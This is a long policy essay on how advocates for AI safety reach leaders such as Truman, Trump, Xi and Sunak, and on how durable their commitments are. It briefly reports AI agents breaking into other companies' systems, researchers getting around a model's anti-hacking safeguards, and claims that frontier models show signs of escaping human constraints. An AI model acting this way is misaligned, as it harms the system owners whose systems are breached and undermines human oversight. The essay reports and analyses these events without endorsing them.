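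The commission's scientific advisers met at the end of October, with J. Robert Oppenheimer in the chair. All eight who attended opposed a crash programme. They doubted that the existing design would work, and the reactors it needed could instead be making material for ordinary atomic bombs. They also objected on moral grounds. Six of them wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that America should set an example by never making it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that other countries could detect a test without inspectors, and that the United States could answer a violation with the atomic bombs it already had. Their proposal was close to what this report calls a conditional commitment.

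The commissioners voted three to two against the bomb, and Truman received their views on November 9. He then asked three officials for a recommendation: Dean Acheson, the secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence; and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who opposed the bomb. The three met as a group only twice. In January the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote a paper rebutting the scientists, and Johnson took it to Truman without first showing it to the other two. Truman told Souers that it made a lot of sense.

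Acheson had listened to Oppenheimer and come away baffled. "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" he asked an aide. On January 31, 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes, the three officials recommended that Truman find out whether the bomb was feasible. Lilienthal had signed the recommendation with misgivings, but when he began to explain them, Truman cut him short and asked whether the Russians could do it. The others said yes, and Truman replied that in that case there was no choice.

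Truman probably decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb because he believed the Soviet Union would build one whatever he did. He told his staff a few days later that there had been no real decision to make. The lobbying still mattered, because Strauss's side had a proposal ready within two weeks of the news of the Soviet atomic test and kept pressing it after losing the Atomic Energy Commission's vote. The public also knew about the hydrogen bomb by then, since a senator had mentioned it on television in November, and Truman would have lost support in Congress if he had rejected it. Oppenheimer, who opposed the bomb, was also badly placed to persuade him. He had told Truman in 1945 that he felt he had blood on his own hands, and Truman did not want to see him again.

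Oppenheimer's committee had prepared an answer to the question Truman asked. The six members who wanted America never to make the bomb argued that an American effort would not deter the Soviet Union, and that America could retaliate about as effectively with the atomic bombs it already had. But when Truman asked on January 31, the officials in the room simply said yes. McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser in the 1960s, later regretted that no one had put a ban on testing the bomb to Truman as a serious option. A ban might not have worked. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But an advocate who wants a president to hold back needs an answer to "What if they do it anyway?", and someone at the final meeting who will give it.

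### The 90-day review and a call from Amazon

Trump's first serious doubts about leaving AI companies alone came from Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) reports that the model rattled the White House in May 2026, and that officials considered a plan for the government to review frontier models for 90 days before release. David Sacks, an investor who had been AI czar during Trump's first year back in office, and industry leaders objected that three months was a very long time in AI and that the delay could help China catch up.

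The order that Trump signed on June 2 shortened the review to a month at most and made it voluntary. He signed it without a livestream or public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The plan shrank after Sacks objected, and Trump had also worried in public about losing America's lead, as Sacks had. But Trump had talked about AI as a race with China long before May, so he may have needed little persuading. Asked about Sacks and other technology investors, a White House spokesman told Axios that Trump listens to a variety of experts.

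Ten days later the government did something much harsher, after a conversation that nobody had planned as lobbying. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards while testing the model. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so the same day.

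On June 12 the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic withdrew both until July. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one conversation leading to a large government action. Jassy was credible because his own company had invested in Anthropic. He took a specific finding to Bessent, who already feared that Mythos could help attackers damage the financial system, and Lutnick had the legal power to act at once.

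Jassy did not get what he seems to have wanted. Nolan's sources say he stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of every company's models, but the government punished only Anthropic, the company he had invested in. Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A leader's existing quarrels may determine how he uses an alarming fact that an advocate brings him.

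### The people around Trump

By September the president's officials were lobbying him in opposite directions. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), summarising *The Atlantic*, lists Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Bessent as open to regulation, and Lutnick as against it. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Wiles and Bessent worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, were wary of anything that might slow development. Senior officials had met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

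*Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes a contest between the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports and tests frontier models, and the White House science office, which has ideas but few legal powers. A White House spokesman called the story fake news. Officials were also debating a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Sacks told ministers at a G20 meeting that he opposed any new regulator because enough laws already covered AI.

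An advocate therefore had to choose between someone Trump listened to, like Sacks, someone who could issue an order, like Lutnick, and someone who decided which papers moved forward, like Wiles. Bessent was probably the best prospect, because he would have to deal with a cyberattack on banks. Wiles later left. According to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, she had coordinated the administration's AI policy for eight months, and her departure left a gap. Anyone who had spent the year building a relationship with her office had to start again.

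Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has a different kind of influence, because his company's success is part of the boom that Trump takes credit for. The best evidence of this influence is the administration's change of policy on Nvidia's H20 chip. It stopped Nvidia from selling the chip to China in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July, days after Huang met Trump. Trump later described bargaining with Huang over the government's share of the revenue, which they settled at 15%. Both men have described their dealings in public, so the evidence linking the meeting to the reversal is stronger than in most cases.

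The experiment with political donors and congressional offices suggests that money also buys attention. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic, unlike other technology companies, had neither courted the president nor hired a "Trump whisperer".

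### "Hoax"

On September 12 Amodei called for a slower pace, and the heads of rival companies agreed with him within hours. The next day Trump acknowledged that AI needed some regulation, without giving details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On September 14 he wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

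That afternoon Huang was being interviewed on stage at a Los Angeles conference organised by Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, when Trump called. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". The call shows how close the two men are, but it can't have caused the posts, which came first.

Sacks and his co-hosts are a more likely influence. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that they had suggested the previous week that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season. Trump's posts called it a conspiracy. He may have taken the idea from them, though he has called many other things hoaxes on his own. Basu's own explanation is that expert warnings give Trump a familiar opponent, while the case for speed suits his instincts. It gives him a race that America is winning, a rising stock market, huge construction projects and famous executives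 competing for his attention.

Meselson's paper on toxins succeeded in 1970 partly because it protected Nixon's credibility, which he cared about. In September 2026 the safety side offered Trump little that he already wanted. It asked him to give up speed to avoid a danger he did not believe in.

### The dinner and the accord

On September 27 Trump and Amodei had dinner at the White House, their first one-on-one meeting. It happened despite a good deal of lobbying against Amodei. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump, one of them told Curi and Caputo for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026). The week of the dinner, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House. It tied Amodei to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about AI, and portrayed the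 movement as a fringe cult. Amodei says he isn't a member.

His opponents sent the White House a second document, which described him as having "a long record of attacking Trump", Constantin (2026) reports in *Let’s go and let’s win*. Nobody has established who wrote it. Either document could work without refuting his argument about AI if it made Trump distrust him. The company lost a court case against the Pentagon's supply chain label two days before the meal, according to ABC News' *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (2026).

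Hours before the dinner, Trump said he would discuss Amodei's proposal with him and summed up his own view as "Let's go and let's win." Their conversation has not been made public. Amodei's essay had at least put the subject on the president's agenda, which few outside advocates have managed. But two days later Trump was still promising not to stifle the technology, so there is no visible sign that the dinner changed his mind about slowing down.

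On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on one page. The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including:

- strong internal controls over their own systems
- independent auditors, who would check whether the systems work as their designers intended
- oversight by independent members of their boards
- work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"

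Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, but none of its reported terms would slow development. Mark Zuckerberg drafted it, according to The Next Web. He had not signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and his company had no interest in a slower pace. Afterwards, Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that the job was done.

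Trump had several reasons to want an agreement to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The accord let him respond to those worries without slowing AI development.

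The administration set up a task force to run AI policy, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the new AI czar. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, told Curi that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete. He and other officials think that audits and reports to company boards could be almost as powerful as regulation, because securities law penalises companies that mislead their investors. This approach would put less pressure on OpenAI, which hasn't sold shares to the public.

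On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the goals in the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes as nonbinding. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also gives a January date for board reviews. The deadlines make the accord easier to check, but they come with no stated consequence for a company that misses one.

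### What caused each turn

| Turn in 2026 | What is known | What is a guess |
|---|---|---|
| May: talk of a 90-day review | It followed the appearance of Mythos | Who, if anyone, convinced Trump that it mattered |
| June 2: a shorter, voluntary review | Sacks and industry leaders had objected to 90 days | Whether Trump would have cut it without them |
| June 12: controls on Anthropic's models | Jassy had spoken to Bessent the day before | How far the Pentagon quarrel made the response harsher |
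| September 14: "hoax" | Amodei's essay and Sacks's "psyop" theory came just before | Whether Trump got the idea from Sacks |
| September 27: the dinner | Trump met Amodei although opponents had circulated memos against him | What they discussed and whether it had any effect |
| September 29: the accord | Zuckerberg drafted it after a run of hacking incidents, before an election | Which pressure mattered most, and whether the dinner helped |
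| December 3: the deadlines | The task force and six companies agreed on them | Whether the companies would have hired auditors anyway |

The people whose influence is visible in these events were nearly all rich or already close to the government. Nobody has traced any of the decisions to a private briefing by a safety organisation. Safety advocates deserve some credit for the general alarm, which probably made it harder for Trump to do nothing. The alarm also came from AI agents breaking into other companies' computers, and from employees like Jacob Coxon, who publicly resigned from Anthropic. It led Trump to accept audits in 2026, but he has not so far accepted a slower pace.

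### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

Rufo Guerreschi's campaign is the purest attempt at targeted persuasion of a president. His coalition wants to win Trump over to an AI treaty with China by privately convincing about a dozen people around him and uniting them behind one proposal.

Guerreschi's strategic memo contains more than 170 pages of psychological profiles of over 15 people, including JD Vance, Steve Bannon, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Pope Leo XIV. The profiles draw on more than 500 articles and videos. Guerreschi concludes that most of these people share religious or other humanist values and are privately uneasy about an unrestrained race to superintelligence. The pitch to Trump appeals to his pride by noting that the United States presented the original Baruch Plan to the United Nations on the day he was born, June 14, 1946, and arguing that "The Deal of the Century"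 could let him succeed where Truman failed.

The coalition has done this with little money. It received $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on AI risk. Brockman and his wife gave MAGA Inc. more than 400 times as much. The coalition spends about $7,500 a month, so its grant would cover eight months. Its staff are volunteers. It counts ten organisations as members and more than 40 experts as advisers, including a former chief cryptologist of the National Security Agency. Guerreschi wants between $150,000 and $400,000 to pay a small team and travel more.

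He reports at least 85 meetings on the October 2025 tour, including 23 with policy officials at AI companies, eight with national security contacts and four with intelligence officials. He doesn't describe the other 50 or so. He claims a route to two of his ten main targets, but has not reported that any target has met him or endorsed the plan. He lists well-known people who have spoken favourably of the Baruch Plan as a model, including Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's Jack Clark, but makes clear that they aren't members.

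Readers who commented on his essay raised several objections, and he answered most of them.

- **Trump's record.** One commenter compared the argument that an unpopular president needs a triumph to expecting a gambler deep in debt to start making good bets. Guerreschi replied that low ratings make Trump more open to trusted advisers with a good plan, and that he might agree out of vanity.
- **Removing Trump instead.** The same commenter thought the coalition should use its influence to help remove him from office. Guerreschi called that extremely unlikely, and said that Vance, who would take over, might be easier to persuade because of his connection with the Pope.
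- **Money.** OpenAI can spend far more to shape policy. Guerreschi answered that money isn't the only thing that moves Trump, and linked to a list of 22 reasons why he could be persuaded.
- **The messengers.** A sympathetic reader worried that the campaign's members were too odd and poorly connected. Guerreschi replied that he grew up among the very wealthy in Italy, played golf at national level, lived in Miami for years and knows people in Palm Beach, near Trump's home. He said that the campaign lacks staff, not access.

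His replies show that he could probably get on with the people around Trump, which matters, but they aren't evidence that those people would take his case to the president. The commenter's point about Trump's record is harder to answer. Trump's pride in the accord somewhat supports Guerreschi's view that Trump likes deals, although he gave up nothing to get it.

Events in September tested part of Guerreschi's theory, that he needed to win only Hassabis and Amodei before the rest would follow. Both publicly supported a slower pace, as did Altman and Musk, who are also on his list. There is no sign that the coalition influenced them. Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called the danger a hoax. Vance, another target, questioned the companies' motives. Guerreschi could fairly reply that a public essay is a poor substitute for a united private approach, and that agreeing to slow down is different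 from supporting a treaty. But the plan gives too little weight to opponents such as Sacks and Huang, who can answer any influencer the coalition wins over.

The coalition has also published its memo online. The people it hopes to persuade can read their own psychological profiles, and so can anyone who wants to warn Trump against the plan. An advocate who studies a leader this closely should keep the notes private and write nothing in them that would be embarrassing if the leader saw it.

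### Who reaches Xi Jinping

Reporters in Washington obtained the hostile documents about Amodei within days. In Beijing such papers rarely become public, so outsiders have to rely on official events such as study sessions, where a scholar lectures the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body after its Standing Committee, and Xi then speaks. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured on AI. Xi called for China to become self-reliant in the technology, but also said that it brought unprecedented risks. The party's General Office, which Cai Qi took over in 2023, controls much of what Xi reads and whom he sees.

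Some of the scientists China's leaders respect are openly worried about AI. In 2024 Xi wrote a warm letter to Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. Yao has joined Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that has produced joint warnings about losing control of AI. He may be the closest Chinese counterpart to Meselson, though there is no public evidence that he has discussed extinction with Xi.

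Xi faces counter-lobbying as well. In February 2025 he invited the heads of private companies, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, to a symposium in Beijing. Ministries and provinces that want growth press for faster adoption of AI. Fear of depending on American technology is also an argument for speed, as fear of China is in Washington.

Foreigners occasionally get to make their case to Xi. Henry Kissinger, who had been urging the United States and China to talk about AI, met Xi in July 2023 at the age of 100. That November Xi and Biden agreed to hold government talks on AI, and a year later they said that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kissinger may have helped, but Biden's officials wanted the talks anyway, so Kissinger's influence is as hard to measure as Meselson's was in 1969.

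Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI at their summit in May 2026, and added the channel for AI incidents in September. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng shortly before the September visit. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Altman and Huang were both due at the state dinner. Altman had just endorsed a slower pace, and Huang sells the chips that both countries want, so Trump could be lobbied from both sides at the dinner.

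In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* doesn't print such things by accident, so at least some senior officials were willing to have the danger taken seriously, but this doesn't show that Xi believes it. China is also behind in the race, so it would gain from persuading the leading country to slow down. Limits on China's own companies would be much better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

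An American advocate can use the essay to answer the question that defeated Oppenheimer. If Chinese leaders also fear losing control of AI, they are less likely to build it anyway when the United States holds back, and a president has more reason to propose that both sides do so. Sacks could show Trump the same essay as proof that China wants America to stop. Trump already leans towards that reading, having written in September that China was the only one happy about the alarm. To convince him, the advocate would need a proposal that China has accepted for itself and a way to check that it complies.

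The scientists who have spent years talking to their Chinese colleagues probably helped them express warnings like those in the essay and feel less alone in doing so. But no public record connects a particular conversation to the decision to publish the essay, and by November the same warnings were in the news everywhere, after AI agents had broken into companies' systems and American executives had called for a slowdown.

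## Making a commitment outlast the leader who gave it

A commitment from a president or a company head lasts, at first, only while that person keeps the job and doesn't change their mind. Roosevelt died in April 1945 without seeing the letter Einstein had written him in March to introduce Szilard. Rishi Sunak lost an election eight months after hosting the first AI safety summit. Leaders who stay in office can also come under new pressure, such as when a company head sees a rival pull ahead.

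Sunak and Joe Biden both acted on AI in the autumn of 2023 and had left office by the end of January 2025. The institute Sunak founded has grown since he left, while Biden's order lasted less than 15 months.

### Sunak's institute

In April 2023 Sunak's government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. On May 24 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss joint action on safety, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). In November he brought representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, to Bletchley Park, where they signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. He also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

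In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers promised that the institute would be "a permanent feature of the AI ecosystem". They also promised to continue its 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. They gave it no power over companies. It would test models that companies agreed to share, and would not be responsible for release decisions.

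During the 2024 election campaign, Labour's Peter Kyle promised to give the institute a basis in law. Labour won in July, and Kyle became technology secretary. The ControlAI adviser leticiagarcia was surprised that an opposition party built on a government's project instead of attacking it. In February 2025 Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and tied its work to national security. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 ministers announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

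The institute's value to an advocate became clearest on November 30, 2026. Andy Burnham, a Labour prime minister about four months into office, told a committee of MPs that the institute had just written to him. He read out its view that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", called the institute "a global asset" and gave Sunak the credit for it (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The same day he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

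Sunak had therefore left behind a gatekeeper whose job includes bringing warnings to whoever is prime minister. Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Other things besides the letter moved Burnham. He had talked to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, and *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) notes that he spoke soon after a cyberattack on the department that pays state benefits.

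### Biden's order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required companies training the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, under a 1950 law on defence production. The Republican platform for the 2024 election promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on the day he took office, January 20, 2025. He cancelled it along with other Biden orders and memoranda, 78 in all according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), so nobody had to win an argument about AI that day.

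The Commerce Department had also created an American AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and it survived. Early in 2025 its director left, and Fortune (2025) reported that neither the institute nor its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had a permanent head. In June the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it stayed in NIST and kept testing models, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, attributes its survival to support from both parties, though he was writing for a group that campaigns for such bodies.

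CAISI has been less stable than the British institute. Chris Fall took over as director in April 2026 and resigned in July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd had asked the White House to let the centre resume publishing its evaluations of frontier models (Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

| | British institute | Biden's order | American institute |
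|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced in 2026 | None of its own | $10 million for 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Officials in many agencies | Two directors gone by July 2026 |
| Party support | Both main parties | Republicans campaigned against it | Some in both parties |
| Legal form | Part of a government department | Executive order | Part of a government department |
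| Position in December 2026 | Renamed and larger | Revoked | Renamed, still testing models |

The American budget figure comes from *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026), an article on a grants-news site. The article also reports that Congress rejected a proposed 43% cut to NIST as a whole.

The British institute has no statute behind it, so a minister could close it without asking Parliament. The American institute had the same weakness and also survived, so legal form doesn't explain why the British one did better. Money and staff probably helped, because closing an organisation, unlike cancelling an order, means dismissing people and explaining why. Party support looks like the biggest difference, but each country changed governing party only once, so nobody can separate these causes.

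Both institutes were also easy to keep because they didn't compel anyone to do anything. Labour promised binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but by October 2026 it had passed no such law (Rough, *AI safety*, 2026). A cross-party committee of MPs points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will get access to a model before release, or that a company will act when the institute judges a model less safe than the company does (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). In both countries, the next government kept the testing but cancelled or postponed the duties on companies.

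### Promises that companies rewrote

On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, to protect their weights from theft and to help users recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Much of this required little change from them. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the companies already tested their models before release and that the promise did not specify how they would test or who would do it.

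*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't publish the details would also score badly, so the scores reflect whether outsiders can check the promises more than whether companies kept them. That still matters to advocates, because a promise nobody can check is little more use to them than a broken one.

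Several companies have since loosened promises of their own.

Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that dropped this unconditional promise. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Nine months later the company delayed a training run. That is some evidence that its leaders still cared about the aim, but they could now choose whether to delay and for how long.

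In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that dangerous models need. In April 2025 it added a clause allowing it to adjust those requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and said it would announce any change. One careless company could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken its commitment.

In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, arguing that democracies should lead the international competition in AI. He was one of the founders who had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. He had held the same job throughout, but his view of the circumstances had changed.

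A promise can also lapse when the people it depends on leave. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would work on controlling superintelligent systems. Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had been struggling to get computing power.

Supporters of voluntary promises told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that such promises are quicker than legislation and let policymakers see how a rule might work before writing it. That is a good reason to accept one as a first step, but the companies still decide whether to take a second. The same is true of the White House accord of September 2026.

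### From a private assurance to a treaty

A leader who agrees with an advocate can express that agreement in forms ranging from a few words in a meeting to a treaty. The more durable forms generally need more people's consent.

| Form | What it takes to win | What it takes to undo | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private assurance | One good meeting | Nothing, and outsiders may never know | Roosevelt's agreement with Bohr |
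| Public promise | A leader willing to face criticism later | A new statement and some bad press | The July 2023 commitments |
| Contract | Something the other side wants | The other side's consent, or its failure to sue | The DeepMind founders' terms with Google |
| Executive order | One signature, once officials agree | One signature | Biden's order |
| New body | A budget, a host department and staff | A minister's decision, dismissals and complaints | Britain's institute |
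| Statute | A majority in the legislature, often after years | Another majority, or ministers who don't use it | The AI powers in Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, unused by October |
| Treaty | Other governments' consent, and in the United States two-thirds of the Senate | Formal withdrawal, or secret cheating | The Biological Weapons Convention |

Contracts are weaker than they look because only the parties can enforce them. After DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they would have had to challenge their own employer to enforce a contract with it.

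A commitment that is harder to get can be worth seeking if it is likely to last longer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year there is a one-in-four chance that the leader leaves or comes under pressure to reverse course. If a private assurance survives that one time in ten, its chance of lasting four years is (1 − 0.25 × 0.9)⁴, or 36%. If a new body survives eight times in ten, its chance is (1 − 0.25 × 0.2)⁴, or 81%. If both would do equal good, asking for the body is the better choice whenever the chance of getting it is more than about 44% of the chance of getting the assurance (0.36 ÷ 0.81). But their benefits often differ. A body that only tests models may last for decades without slowing anything down, while a company head's private promise might delay a dangerous release next month.

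A treaty, the last entry in the table, can fail while remaining in force. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty on a huge scale without ever leaving it. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Matthew Meselson, whose papers had helped to end the American programme, found that explanation plausible for years. He established the truth only after he was able to take a team to the city in 1992 and map where the victims had been.

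Governments negotiated from 1995 until July 2001 to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States then rejected the draft because it thought the inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. Checks left out of a treaty at the start may be very hard to add later. A US–China agreement to slow AI without access to each other's data centres would hold back whichever country kept its word.

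The American side of the ban lasted better. By the time Nixon resigned in 1974, the army had destroyed its stockpile and the government had turned part of Fort Detrick into a cancer research centre. A successor who wanted the weapons back would have had to rebuild the programme, which is harder than cancelling an order.

### What to secure while the leader is still willing

The leader's attention is likely to last months, so the order matters.

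1. Get people hired and several years of money committed. The British institute had both before the election, and they gave the next government something to lose.
2. Ask the opposition to support the project in public before an election, as Labour did. An advocate who briefs only the leader's side may turn the issue into a party one.
3. Have the binding part drafted early, even if it can't pass yet. Companies will resist a law on access to their models less while they are already granting that access voluntarily.
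4. Agree on how the promise can end. A company head who means to keep a safety policy loses little by promising 90 days' public notice, written reasons and a board vote before weakening it.
5. Build in a way for outsiders to check from the first day.
6. Don't fight over the name. Both institutes lost the word "safety" in 2025 and went on testing models.

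## What the strategy does to advocates' credibility

Private persuasion can make people trust a movement less even when it changes a leader's mind. People who were not in the room learn about the meeting later from reporters, lawsuits or opponents, and ask who arranged it and who paid. Advocates who were not involved may lose credibility too. Outsiders usually suspect that the advocates work for the industry, hide their influence, serve a single party or rich patron, or tell leaders something different from what they tell the public.

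### The suspicion of working for industry

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. Advocates known for good relations with those leaders may be distrusted too. Yet 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, a policy some of those leaders say they want.

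Journalists have already reported on some of the ties between AI safety advocates and AI companies. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the reach of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance. It funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk, and it also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. An Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board, and the foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Several experts backed by Open Philanthropy money wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it.

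Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, replied that rules aimed at frontier models would burden the richest companies and leave small ones alone. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Sam Altman supported licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it, which fits badly with the idea that the network was working for Anthropic. Levine's reply doesn't fully answer Raji, because a rule can cost a large company money and still keep out a smaller one that grows large enough to be covered. The network's ties to Anthropic were real, but they don't prove that it acted to benefit the company.

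David Sacks makes a similar charge from the right. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would hurt its competitors. Axios reports that he used the phrase again about Amodei's proposals of November 2026. He also talks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Basu describes as his name for a well-funded network that includes former Biden officials. That description is partly accurate. Two of the people in Politico's article, Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott, had worked in Biden's White House before joining RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. But the money doesn't show that anyone manufactured the alarm, because a funder can also pay people to study a real danger. Sacks isn't a neutral judge either, since he is a technology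 investor and co-chairs a presidential science council whose members include Mark Zuckerberg.

Some people inside the movement think the companies did capture it. Richard Ngo, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote after leaving that the most important lesson of the past decade is how "AI safety" came to be "so heavily captured by AGI companies" (Ngo). He thinks the remedy begins with people being willing to discuss the companies honestly. This charge is more awkward for targeted persuasion than Sacks's, because companies can capture advocates without bribing them. An advocate who depends on a chief executive for access has a reason to keep quiet about what happened in earlier meetings. Not every advocate with such ties keeps quiet. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis to his first major investor, and now campaigns for governments to stop companies like Hassabis's.

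### The suspicion of hidden influence

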